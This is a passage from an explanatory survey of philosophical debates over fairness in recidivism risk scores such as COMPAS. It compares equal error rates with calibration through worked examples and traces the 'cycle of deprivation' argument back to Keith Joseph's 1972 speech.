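Long's test also counts against equalising error rates by setting a different cutoff for each race. Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, point out that a stricter cutoff for white defendants disadvantages all of them in advance, because each would face a more lenient cutoff if Black. Separate prediction models for each race, however, could in principle benefit both groups. Purves and Davis leave open whether this difference makes separate cutoffs wrong.

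### The argument from implausible recommendations

Long also argues that if unequal false positive rates were a kind of unfairness, there would always be some fairness reason to raise the threshold for the group with the higher base rate or lower it for the other group. Long thinks that in some cases there is no such reason. In the grading example, equalizing the rates would require the teacher to raise grades in Section 2 just because more of its papers deserved a B.

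Long also considers a scheme that gives cash to defendants at high risk of re-arrest. A false positive here is someone who receives the money and is not re-arrested. With COMPAS scores, the false positive rate would again be higher among Black defendants. Equalising it would require a higher cutoff for them, so some Black defendants would get nothing while white defendants at the same risk were paid.

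In this scheme, a false negative means failing to pay someone who needed help. White defendants in Broward County had the higher false negative rate, so equalising this error alone would also move money towards them. A defender of equal error rates therefore can't avoid the problem by saying that only harmful errors matter and that this is the harmful one.

Diabetes screening is a similar case. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used American health data and treated screening as worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5 per cent. Screening everyone above that level misses 1.7 per cent of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1 per cent of Asian patients with it. Cutoffs of 0.9 per cent for white patients and 2.5 per cent for Asian patients would equalise the two rates at 0.7 per cent. But doctors would then screen some white patients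 who did not need it and turn away some Asian patients who did.

These cases suggest that requiring equal error rates is a bad general rule, but they do not quite establish Long's stronger claim that unequal rates provide no reason to change anything. Someone could think that the white defendants whom the cash scheme missed have a slight complaint, but reject the adjustment because other considerations outweigh that complaint. There are also ways to bring the rates together without using different thresholds. More accurate predictions can narrow the gap, and a court that detained nobody would have a false positive rate of zero in every group.

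### Why the measure resembles a fair lottery

Long suggests that equal false positive rates appeal to people because they look like the result of a fair lottery. Suppose organisers know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to join a caving trip, but there are only 120 places. A fair lottery gives each person the same chance of missing out, 30 in 150 or 20 per cent (Long mistakenly gives 25 per cent). The share of eligible people who miss out is then about the same for men and women, and it is calculated in the same way as the false positive rate.

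The organisers can hold this lottery because they know who is eligible. A court does not know which defendants would avoid re-arrest, so it cannot draw lots among them. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari still think something like the lottery's equality should apply under uncertainty. In their view, a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal treatment have different statistical prospects. This principle supports equal error rates if the feature that justifies detention is future re-arrest, but it supports Long's view if that feature is present risk.

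### Hedden's coins and rooms

Hedden takes a predictor that is clearly fair and checks which statistical criteria it violates. In his example, people draw coins at random and then draw lots for Room A or Room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that number as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

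In Hedden's example, 12 people in Room A have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In Room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the tosses match the labels, 10 of the 20 coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
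| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Researchers have proposed equality on each of these ten measures as a condition of fairness, and this predictor fails all ten. It satisfies only an eleventh condition, calibration within groups, because coins with a given label land heads as often as the label indicates. The ten include positive predictive value, so the example counts against Northpointe's favoured measure as well as ProPublica's. Room B has more errors because its coins' chances of landing heads are closer to 0.5, not because the rooms have unequal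 base rates.

One objection is that a prediction about coins harms nobody, so fairness is not at issue. Hedden replies that prizes and penalties could depend on the predictions without anyone being treated unfairly because of their room. A more serious objection is that rooms are unlike races, because nobody has been oppressed for being in Room A and the room does not affect how a coin lands. Hedden accepts this, but says that a single fair predictor that violates a criterion proves that fairness does not always require that criterion. That is correct, but it leaves open whether fairness requires equal error rates between groups with a particular history. Hedden also accepts that a violation can be evidence of unfairness.

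Hedden argues that the unfairness in a case like COMPAS may lie in society or in how the score is used. He compares the score to a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. A city could keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners, and a state could likewise keep an accurate score and change the thresholds or pay reparations. Hedden concedes that such remedies may be politically impossible, in which case there can be good reason to alter or abandon even a fair predictor.

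Others disagree about whether a prediction can be unfair apart from its use. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) argue that only the use of a model in its context creates unfairness. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that models must meet standards of justice separate from those for the decisions they inform.

### The reply that people are not coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that Hedden's example involves an unusual kind of probability. Somebody can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a court cannot release one defendant a thousand times, so the designers of COMPAS had to use records of what happened to other people. Hedden's example therefore shows only that equal error rates are unnecessary for fairness when a probability comes from data about the individual alone. They might still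 be necessary when it comes from data about others.

They think this difference matters morally because of a duty to treat people as individuals. An insurer could base a driver's premium on that driver's own accidents or on the accidents of other people of the same age. The second method charges the driver for other people's accidents. Stronger considerations, such as preventing serious harm, can override the duty. But Viganò and colleagues suggest that a prediction based on other people's data may be fair only if the harm from its errors falls proportionately on different groups, and that equal error rates might make it proportionate.

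In a short summary of *People are not coins* that has the same title, Hertweck (2023) says that the paper disputes the relevance of Hedden's argument to machine learning, but not its correctness. This objection has less force against a more general version of the argument, which Hedden also gives. Suppose a tool predicts re-arrest from other people's records, and the people it scores are sent to two rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody is treated unfairly because of their room. A defender of equal error rates could reply that race matters in a way that rooms do not. In that case, the reason error rates should be equal is the history of the groups, not the source of the data.

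The duty also does not by itself support equal error rates. Defendants of every race have the same complaint about being judged by other people's behaviour, and equal error rates would not remove it. The argument depends on the separate idea that harm should be proportionate. Viganò and colleagues leave open what that means, and claim only that equal error rates could turn out to be necessary.

### Infra-marginality

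A court can apply one standard to everybody and still have unequal error rates. It applies the same standard if it starts detaining people in each group at the same level of risk, so the relevant cases are those at the margin, close to the threshold. False positive rates also depend on people far from it. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality, a term from economics and statistics.

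Suppose a court estimates each defendant's risk of re-arrest exactly right and detains everyone whose risk is 50 per cent or more. It has 100 defendants from each of two districts, North and South, and every defendant has a risk of either 20 or 60 per cent.

| District | Defendants at 10% risk (released) | Defendants at 20% risk (released) | Defendants at 60% risk (detained) | Would not be re-arrested if released | Of these, detained | False positive rate |
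|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| South | 0 | 80 | 20 | 72 | 8 | 11% |
| North, after new drug arrests | 100 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 20 | 13% |

The court treats the two districts identically, but North's false positive rate is three times South's because more of its defendants have a 60 per cent risk. The last row adds numbers to an example from Corbett-Davies and Goel. Police in North start arresting people for minor drug offences, which brings in 100 new defendants with a 10 per cent risk, all of whom the court releases. North's false positive rate falls from 33 to 13 per cent, even though nobody is better off and the police have arrested 100 more people.

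Corbett-Davies and Goel found a similar problem in the Broward data, using a model that estimated the risk of arrest for a violent offence. The base rate was 21 per cent for Black defendants and 12 per cent for white defendants. The model ranked a re-arrested person above one who was not 76 per cent of the time among Black defendants and 75 per cent among white defendants. Worse information about Black defendants therefore could not explain their higher false positive rate.

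They then made the scores of Black defendants less informative by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving everyone in each merged group the group's average score. With the detention threshold fixed at 25 per cent, the false positive rates became equal only when the ranking for Black defendants was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Many of the Black defendants above the threshold would then have been there by bad luck.

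In a revised version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) prove that the decision rules that do the most good almost never have equal error rates. They assume that people agree on the harms and benefits of each decision and that one decision does not affect the value of another.

Infra-marginality is a strong objection to treating unequal error rates as proof of a double standard. However, it does not show that the resulting burdens are acceptable, because it takes the threshold and each group's distribution of risk as given. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that past discrimination helped produce the differences in re-arrest rates, but they think it is misleading to call a score unfair for measuring those differences accurately.

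Error rates are more informative when there is no reason to expect a task to be harder for one group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of speech-recognition systems that made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers.

### What the critics still ask of a score

Long and Hedden both defend calibration. If a score of 8 means an 80 per cent risk for white defendants and a 60 per cent risk for Black defendants, a judge who detains everyone with an 8 detains Black defendants at a lower risk, just as if the court had openly set a lower threshold for them. Long therefore considers calibration necessary for fairness when mistakes are equally harmful to everyone. Hedden defends it more tentatively, on the grounds that a score should be equally good evidence about people in every group. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, challenge this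 view with two cases, one in which unequal calibration is unfair and one in which it is not.

A calibrated score can still be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants. Within each neighbourhood, Black and white applicants default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in neighbourhoods with higher default rates. If the bank ignores income and credit history and scores people only by neighbourhood, its scores are calibrated by race, yet it can use them to refuse Black applicants who would repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore ask for the most accurate estimates that the available information allows, and usually for the same threshold for everyone. They also ask designers to check that the score predicts the right outcome. Long adds that biased policing may make a re-arrest score miscalibrated for judges who read it as the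 risk of a new crime.

Calibration can also require a score to use group membership. Hedden imagines two rooms of unlabeled coins. Every coin in Room A has a 0.1 chance of landing heads, and every coin in Room B has a 0.3 chance. Only a predictor that uses the room can be calibrated. Hedden would rather let the predictor do so than give up calibration.

### COMPAS and sex

A similar conflict arises with COMPAS, which scores men and women on the same scale. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that in Broward County, less than half of women with a score of 7 were re-arrested, compared with more than 60 per cent of men with the same score. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Downey (2025) used ProPublica's file and its cutoff between 4 and 5 to calculate the measures for each sex.

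| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 35.7% | 47.3% |
| False positive rate | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| False negative rate | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 51.3% | 63.5% |
| Share of low scores followed by no re-arrest | 75.7% | 67.0% |

According to Downey, COMPAS gives women scores one or two points higher than men with the same risk, even though it is almost perfectly fair to women by ProPublica's standard of equal error rates. A judge who detained everyone above a given score would hold some women while releasing men who were more likely to be re-arrested. This is good evidence that equal error rates do not guarantee fair treatment. Equalizing the positive predictive values would require cutoffs of about 6.8 for women and 3.4 for men, which would give false positive rates of 9 and 39 per cent respectively. The base rates and predictive values in the file are probably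 too high, because it includes the surplus re-arrested defendants that Barenstein found.

The case is also a problem for Long's no-preference argument. A woman would have received the same score as a man with the same answers and record. On that comparison, she has no reason to wish she were a man, so miscalibration would not be unfair to her. To explain her complaint, Long has to compare her with a man of the same risk, who would have scored lower. But if the comparison can hold risk fixed, a defender of equal error rates will ask why it cannot hold the outcome fixed instead. Long has to answer that a court can estimate risk but cannot know the outcome.

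Designers can usually correct this kind of miscalibration by including sex in the model. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and in 2016 its Supreme Court accepted the practice, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate.

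## What is the case for equal error rates?

Long and Hedden conclude that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman agrees but thinks error rates are a better indicator of fair treatment than calibration is. Other philosophers argue that fairness does require equal error rates, at least under certain moral assumptions or when errors are counted differently.

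### Hellman on belief and action

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) begins by distinguishing what to believe from what to do. If a bat gets into a house where a baby is sleeping, a doctor may think it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but still recommend treatment, because untreated rabies is fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrong civil verdict.

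Hellman holds that calibration and predictive parity concern what to believe, since they ensure that a score is equally good evidence about members of each group. In her view, fairness is about how to treat people, which also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. She illustrates the difference with an invented medical test given to 100 people in each of two groups.

| Measure | Greens | Blues |
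|---|---|---|
| Sick people with a positive result | 60 | 16 |
| Healthy people with a positive result | 20 | 5 |
| Sick people with a negative result | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy people with a negative result | 14 | 57 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 75% | 76% |
| Share of negative results that are right | 70% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 59% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 9% | 58% |

A doctor can trust the test result about equally for both groups. But most healthy Greens get a false alarm, while it misses most sick Blues.

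Hellman proposes error ratio parity, which requires the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate to be the same in each group. This is weaker than equal error rates, because a group with a false positive rate of 20 per cent and a false negative rate of 10 per cent has the same ratio as one with rates of 40 and 20 per cent. In Broward County the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

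The ratio matters because it seems to show how a system weighs one mistake against the other. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Airport security staff make the opposite choice, searching many harmless passengers to avoid missing one terrorist. A court with different ratios for different races would appear, in Hellman's words, to "treat blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen".

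### Why Hellman treats the disparity as a warning

Hellman concedes that the ratio can be a misleading sign of the standard of proof, because it also depends on who comes before the court. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met, a fair court would free nearly all of them, and the ratio would change even though the standard of proof stayed the same.

The example of North and South in the previous section shows the same thing. In North, the court detained 20 people who would not have been re-arrested and released 10 who were re-arrested. In South, the numbers were 8 and 16. False positives outnumbered false negatives by two to one in North, and the reverse was true in South, although the court applied the same standard to both.

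Hellman therefore treats a disparity as a reason to investigate. The difference in base rates that produces it may come from biased arrest data, or from an earlier injustice that the score would carry forward. In *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 US Supreme Court case about the sale of beer to young men, Justice Brennan doubted the arrest figures for drunk driving because he suspected that police arrested reckless young men but escorted reckless young women home. Such a bias matters more when the gap in error ratios is large, which justifies spending more to check the data.

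The legal scholar Aziz Huq would judge a tool by its effect on the whole minority group, including people whom detention protects from crime. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that wrongly gives low grades to many well-prepared men. Those grades might help other men who compete for the same jobs, but the exam would still be unfair to the men who took it. This reply works for fairness among the people a tool scores, but it does not settle whether a court should use the tool, since that decision also affects possible victims.

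The division between belief and action is harder to defend, because judges act on what a score leads them to believe. Miscalibration can therefore lead to unequal treatment, as the COMPAS scores of women showed. Hellman accepts that an inaccurate test can be unfair, depending on whom the inaccuracy hurts. This weakens the claim that calibration is ill-suited to measuring fairness, but not the advice to investigate.

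### Counting errors by risk instead of outcome

Hedden's coin example and the problem of infra-marginality both depend on the usual definition of an error, under which a person whose risk was 60 per cent counts as a false positive if they happen not to be re-arrested. A revised version of equalized odds instead defines an error by whether the person met the standard for detention at the time of the decision.

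Suppose the standard is an objective chance of re-arrest of at least 50 per cent. An objective chance, like a coin's bias, is a fact about the world whether or not anyone knows it. The revised criterion requires people who meet the standard to be equally likely to be labelled high-risk whatever their group. The same must hold among people who do not meet it.

This version avoids both objections because, on the revised definition, neither the predictor nor the court makes any errors. In Hedden's example, everyone with a coin biased towards heads gets a prediction of heads, and nobody else does. In North and South, the court detains everyone at or above the threshold and nobody below it.

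The criterion can still detect unfairness when a tool has imperfect information. Social disadvantage tends to produce evidence of risk, even about people who pose little risk. Someone with few job prospects, for example, may appear dangerous from the available evidence without being so. In the following invented example, everyone has a true risk of either 20 or 60 per cent, and the tool sorts 100 people from each group imperfectly.

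| Group and label | People with 60% risk | People with 20% risk | Expected re-arrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, labelled high-risk | 40 | 10 | 52% |
| Group A, labelled low-risk | 10 | 40 | 28% |
| Group B, labelled high-risk | 16 | 4 | 52% |
| Group B, labelled low-risk | 16 | 64 | 28% |

Each label means the same in both groups. Yet among people whose true risk is 20 per cent, the tool gives the high-risk label to 10 of 50 in Group A (20 per cent) and only 4 of 68 in Group B (6 per cent). Equal error rates again conflict with calibration, and this time bad luck after the decision can't explain the conflict.

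Long could answer that a court must act on its evidence and cannot see objective chances any more than it can see the future. A defender of the criterion has to accept that a court may act unfairly without being able to know it. That is not absurd, since an innocent person convicted on misleading evidence also has a complaint. But it makes the criterion hard to use. ProPublica's files record re-arrests, not chances, so the gap in error rates they show cannot establish a violation. The criterion also assumes that re-arrest has objective chances between 0 and 1. If each re-arrest were already certain or impossible at the time of the decision, the revised criterion would be the same as the original.

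### Fair equality of chances

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, argue that statistics alone cannot identify the right measure. Somebody first has to decide what justifies treating people unequally, and what counts as a benefit or harm. Their principle has three variables. J is whatever justifies the inequality, U is the benefit or harm, and G is membership of a group that matters across much of social life, such as a race. A procedure is fair only if, for any two groups g and g′ and every value j,

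E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j)

The principle requires that people with the same justification (J) have the same average benefit or harm in every group. It requires equal error rates if the actual outcome justifies the treatment and the decision helps or harms people. It requires predictive parity if the decision is the justification and the outcome is the benefit or harm.

Loi and colleagues give the example of a city that gives cash to families to keep children in school. They assume that the money should go to children who would otherwise drop out, so those children should have the same chance of receiving it whatever their race. Long reaches the opposite verdict on a similar scheme. Loi and colleagues admit that the result looks odd, since the white children who received money could be less likely to drop out than the Black children who received it.

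Their example for predictive parity is a company that advises amateurs whether they can safely drive a Formula 1 car. To illustrate the logic, they adopt what they call an unusual moral theory, in which drivers the company has cleared to race deserve to survive and drivers it has warned have no comparable claim. Under this theory, drivers who receive the same advice should have the same chance of survival in every group. The theory is hard to apply to a court, which is meant to treat a high-risk label as evidence of something that justifies detention, not as a justification in itself.

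Loi and colleagues also revise Long's grading example. A marker gives a B to 300 of 303 Buddhist students and an A to 300 of 303 Muslim students. In each group, two-thirds of the As and two-thirds of the Bs are correct. But a paper that deserves an A gets one 99.5 per cent of the time if the student is Muslim, and 2 per cent of the time if the student is Buddhist. This gap looks unfair. Long could reply that the problem is the marker, who seems to grade mainly by religion and ignore the papers, which would be wrong whatever the error rates.

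Loi and colleagues also object that Hedden's rooms are unlike races. They offer little argument for treating race differently and appeal mainly to intuition. If courts convicted 30 per cent of innocent Black men and 20 per cent of innocent white men, most people would see an injustice even if something other than race caused the gap.

That intuition does not transfer easily to risk scores. Innocence is a fact about the past, and it gives a defendant a claim to acquittal at trial. Whether a person will be re-arrested is usually still open when a judge decides on bail. If present risk justifies detention, the principle supports the revised criterion based on objective chances rather than the rates ProPublica calculated. If detention also does more harm to members of one group, equal error rates would not be enough, because the same rate of mistakes would harm that group more.

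Equal error rates do not give individuals equal chances either. Castro and Loi make this point in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, replying to the philosopher Sune Holm, who defended such measures as giving people with equal claims an equal chance. Most scoring tools are deterministic, so each person's chance of a wrong label is either 0 or 1. As with calibration, error rates could also be equal between races and between sexes but worse for Black women. A defence of equal error rates therefore has to explain why equality between groups matters in addition to fairness to individuals.

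### Predictive justice

Most of these arguments concern how scores affect people, but Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that a prediction can be open to moral criticism whatever its effects. They hold that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately worsening it for advantaged ones.

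This principle does not require equality, so designers may leave a gap that they cannot reasonably close. A model that performs equally well for everyone can still violate it if a model that works better for disadvantaged people is available. The principle also gives designers no reason to make predictions worse for an advantaged group when nobody else gains.

Whether COMPAS performed equally well for Black and white defendants depends on how performance is measured. Its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants, its false negative rate was higher for white defendants, and it ranked people by risk about equally well in both groups. Someone who accepts the principle still has to choose among the measures that ProPublica and Northpointe disputed.

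Scantamburlo and colleagues think only the use of a model can be unfair, so they might also question whether an inaccurate score wrongs anyone if nobody reads it. Lazar and Stone connect their theory to the view that people can wrong each other by what they believe. That is plausible when someone thinks badly of a friend on weak evidence, but less plausible when a score goes unread. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) raises a different objection, that predictive justice cannot fully explain why two algorithms seem morally different when both track crime patterns and both burden some demographic groups more than others. For courts, the most useful part of Lazar and Stone's theory is the duty to improve predictions about disadvantaged people where feasible.

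### Lippert-Rasmussen's case against calibration

Critics of equal error rates usually defend calibration instead. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not demand calibration in ordinary hiring. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs. Because past sexism kept women from gaining experience, 180 men but only 20 women are qualified. A hiring committee judges 90 per cent of applicants correctly, whatever their sex or qualifications.

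| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified applicants judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those judged qualified who are qualified | 84% | 27% |

The committee's verdicts are miscalibrated, because the same verdict means something very different for men and for women. Yet the committee would pass an audit study, in which researchers send employers identical applications under men's and women's names and compare the responses. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would see no unfair bias in this case. If miscalibration is not unfair in hiring, and courts are no different in this respect, then it is not always unfair in court.

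He finds no relevant difference between the two settings. It should not matter whether a computer or a committee reaches the same verdicts, whether the decision brings a benefit or a harm, whether the evidence is about the individual, or whether the state decides. He also turns Long's no-preference argument against calibration. An unqualified man has a 10 per cent chance of being judged qualified and would have the same chance if he were a woman, so he has no reason to wish he were one.

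Correcting for sex would also be harsh. If the committee accounted for the base rates and hired only people who were more likely than not to be qualified, it would reject every woman, including the 18 qualified women it now accepts. This is a drawback of letting a predictor use group membership to stay calibrated, which Hedden was willing to do.

An audit study tests whether changing only a person's race or sex changes the decision. COMPAS would pass for race, because race is not an input, but a court that equalised error rates by using different cutoffs for Black and white defendants would fail. So an audit study does not favour equal error rates either. The example weakens the claim that fairness always requires calibration, but it gives little support to Lippert-Rasmussen's further suggestion that equalising error rates would make courts fairer. He does not claim that courts should equalise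 them all things considered, since they must also weigh crime prevention and political legitimacy.

### Castro on formal fairness

In *Just Machines*, Castro argues that both measures are too narrow. He imagines a calibrated tool called ASTROLABE. In each race, 20 per cent of the people it labels low-risk and 80 per cent of those it labels high-risk are re-arrested, but its false positive rate is 33 per cent for Black defendants and 11 per cent for white defendants. If police arrest Black people more often for crimes that both groups commit equally, ASTROLABE exaggerates Black defendants' risk of offending, even though it is perfectly calibrated for re-arrest. A second tool, SEXTANT, corrects for the biased policing, which makes it fairer but means it is not calibrated for re-arrest.

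A defender of calibration can reply that SEXTANT is closer to being calibrated for crime, the outcome the court cares about. That seems right, and it means the example counts only against calibration for the wrong outcome. But calibration for crime is much harder to check, because most crime goes unrecorded.

Castro also rejects equal error rates. Men commit more violent offences than women, so a tool could equalise the false positive rates by labelling women high-risk at a lower level of risk. That would penalise some women for men's behaviour.

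Castro argues that both measures test only formal fairness, the equal and impartial application of a rule, and not whether the rule itself is good. A court could impartially follow the rule "detain the people who will be re-arrested" even if that rule is unfair, for instance because of how the police make arrests. Formal fairness still matters, because a court that applied a good rule more harshly to one race would be acting unjustly.

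### Fairness criteria as evidence

In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher proposes that researchers stop treating such measures as definitions of fairness. They usually treat a measure as necessary for fairness when they audit a tool, and as sufficient when they train a tool to satisfy it. Fleisher collects counterexamples to both uses. In one, a city recommends removing lead paint from every house because missing a single case could poison a child. The top score of 10 corresponds to a higher risk in Black-owned houses, where lead paint is more common. The score is therefore not calibrated by race, but nobody has a reasonable complaint.

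Fleisher argues that violating a statistical fairness measure can be evidence that a tool, or the social system around it, is unfair, and that satisfying the measure can be evidence of fairness. The strength of this evidence depends on what else people know about the case, and further information can cancel it. This account extends Hellman's view of error ratios to the other statistical measures and explains how ProPublica and Northpointe could both offer relevant evidence without either settling the matter.

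The account still needs an independent idea of fairness, because an error gap has to be evidence of something other than itself. Error gaps are also limited as evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If two groups have the same base rate and the task should be equally hard for both, a large gap is surprising and suggests that something is wrong with the tool. If the base rates differ, even a fair tool will usually produce a gap if it is imperfect. If 95 per cent of fair tools and 99 per cent of unfair ones had such a gap, finding one would raise the odds that a tool is unfair by only about 4 per cent.

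Broward County is closer to the second case, because the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates. The gap is therefore weak evidence against COMPAS itself and a stronger reason to examine the arrest records and living conditions behind the base rates.

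## How does the cycle-of-deprivation argument run?

Anyone who thinks the racial gap in false positive rates is unjust, even though it comes mostly from different base rates, has to explain what is wrong with the conditions that produced those rates, or with adding to them. The cycle-of-deprivation argument is an attempt to do this. It has five premises:

1. Past injustice and poverty have raised the measured base rate of re-arrest in some communities. (Empirical, apart from the judgement that the past treatment was unjust.)
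2. If a court uses a calibrated score and one threshold for everyone, false positives will be more common among people from those communities. (Mostly mathematical.)
3. Detaining somebody who would not have been re-arrested does more harm if that person has less to fall back on, such as savings, a secure job or relatives who can help. (Empirical.)
4. These harms make later arrests more likely, and so raise the community's measured risk again. (Empirical.)
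5. A state should not help to reproduce a disadvantage that injustice created if it can avoid doing so at a reasonable cost. (Moral.)

The conclusion is that the courts, or the legislators who write their rules, should correct for the effect.

The mathematical premise is true in most realistic cases, but not all. In the earlier example of North and South, the new drug defendants reduced North's base rate to 25 per cent, below South's 28 per cent, yet North still had the higher false positive rate. A higher base rate guarantees a higher false positive rate only if other quantities, such as the predictive value and the false negative rate, are the same for both groups.

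The conclusion does not specify a remedy. A court could equalise error rates, set a higher threshold for the affected communities or detain fewer people from every group, and each option needs a further argument about its drawbacks. The qualifier "at a reasonable cost" is also important, because some of the people a court releases will harm others, often their own neighbours.

People who would have been re-arrested can also lose a job or a home while in jail, and that loss may make a later arrest more likely. If the premises about harm are true, they count against detention in deprived communities generally. Mistaken detention differs only in that the public gets no benefit from it.

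### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "cycle of deprivation" comes from British social policy. Sir Keith Joseph, Secretary of State for Social Services in Edward Heath's government, used it on 29 June 1972 in a speech to a conference of the Pre-School Playgroups Association in Westminster. According to *Sir Keith Joseph and the cycle speech* (2007), a chapter in a history of the idea, the speech went through 11 drafts and made no headlines, but both left and right welcomed it. Joseph gave two more speeches on the theme in 1973, and one linked the cycle to a government scheme called Preparation for Parenthood.

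Joseph applied his theory to families rather than courts. In the *Spectator* column *Deprived cycle*, Smith (1972) summarised it as the process by which the problems of "disturbed families" multiply over generations. Joseph started from the claim that a small number of these families took up a large share of social services. He accepted that the government would also have to tackle poverty, bad housing and poor schools, but he was mainly interested in how parents behaved. Smith, a former social worker, added an observation relevant to the premise about having less to fall back on. Most of the families with many problems were isolated, but a few had neighbours who helped them decorate, mended the television and lent them money, so poverty is an imperfect guide to how much support a person has.

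The speech led to a large research programme on "transmitted deprivation", which the government ran with the Social Science Research Council (Welshman, 2005, *Ideology, Social Science, and Public Policy*). Michael Rutter and Nicola Madge published *Cycles of Disadvantage* in 1976, and *The Cycle of Deprivation* (2008) still called the cycle "alleged".

Later research has found that disadvantage often persists between generations but that many families break the pattern. Schoon and Melis (2019), in *Intergenerational transmission of family adversity*, used a study of people born in Britain in one week of 1970. They sorted the parents' families by 15 indicators, including unemployment, overcrowding and depression, and did the same for the children at age 42. About 40 per cent of the parents' families fell into one of two high-risk groups, but only 23 per cent of the children were in a moderate-risk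 or high-risk group at 42. More than two-fifths of the children from high-risk families must therefore have moved into a low-risk group, even if that entire 23 per cent came from high-risk families.

That calculation assumes that the people who stayed in the study were typical, but more than a third of participants had dropped out. Some of the movement also reflects national changes, since the share of overcrowded homes fell from 17 to 8 per cent. People who did not grow up poor can also become poor. A post on the political blog Left Foot Forward estimates that only about half of the people who were poor at age 30 in 2000 had been poor as teenagers.

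These findings weaken any claim that deprivation inevitably reproduces itself, but the argument about risk scores depends only on a tendency that courts make worse. "Cycle of deprivation" is a convenient label for this argument, not an established term in the fairness literature, where scholars write about compounding injustice, racial stratification, patterned inequality or feedback loops. Welshman (2002) found in *The cycle of deprivation and the concept of the underclass* that even in British politics, people used the phrase with little sense of its history.

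### Four versions of the argument

People who make the argument often run together four claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

The simplest version of the argument is that each error does more harm to someone who is already disadvantaged. Suppose a court mistakenly detains two people for a week. One has savings and a salaried job, and the other is paid by the day and behind on rent. The second person probably loses more. This claim does not depend on history, race or where anyone lives, and a court could respond to it by asking each defendant about work and housing.

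Another claim is that errors do more harm when they are concentrated in one place. Suppose the first detention in a neighbourhood does one unit of harm, and each further detention there does 0.1 units more than the one before, because fewer neighbours are left to mind children or lend money. Ten detentions would then do 10 units of harm if each were in a different neighbourhood, and 14.5 if all were in the same one. Harm could grow this way even if every detainee were equally poor. A court would then have a reason to consider how many people it had already detained from an area, which a score for one defendant does not include.

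Compounding injustice means using the effects of an earlier injustice as the reason to disadvantage its victim further. This is a moral claim about where a person's risk came from. It could apply to a single defendant whose detention did no more harm than anyone else's and had no effect on their neighbours.

Finally, there may be a self-reinforcing loop in which detention raises later risk scores. This causal claim could be true even of a community that had become poor through bad luck. The loop may also level off. If every 10 detentions led to 2 more, and those led to further detentions at the same rate, the original 10 would eventually become 12.5. With 5 more for every 10, they would become 20. The size of the effect therefore matters as much as its existence. A loop can run through people's behaviour, if jail makes crime more likely, or through the records alone, if an arrest draws more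 police attention.

A defendant from a wealthy family whose violence stems from childhood abuse could complain of compounded injustice, but probably not of greater harm or of errors concentrated where they live. Someone who lost a job when a factory closed could complain of the last two but probably not the first. Evidence for one version of the argument is therefore not evidence for the others, and a remedy for one complaint may not address another.

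### Racial stratification

Aziz Huq gives the most detailed account of what a cycle would mean for courts in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019). He argues that American criminal justice matters for racial equality chiefly because it helps to keep Black Americans in a lower social position. Public debate has long linked Black people with crime, the police have stopped them more but protected them less, officials have tended to treat them more harshly, and the system's side effects on their families and neighbourhoods appear to be larger. Huq bases the state's duty on the fact that it now helps to maintain this position, regardless of whether it was responsible for creating it.

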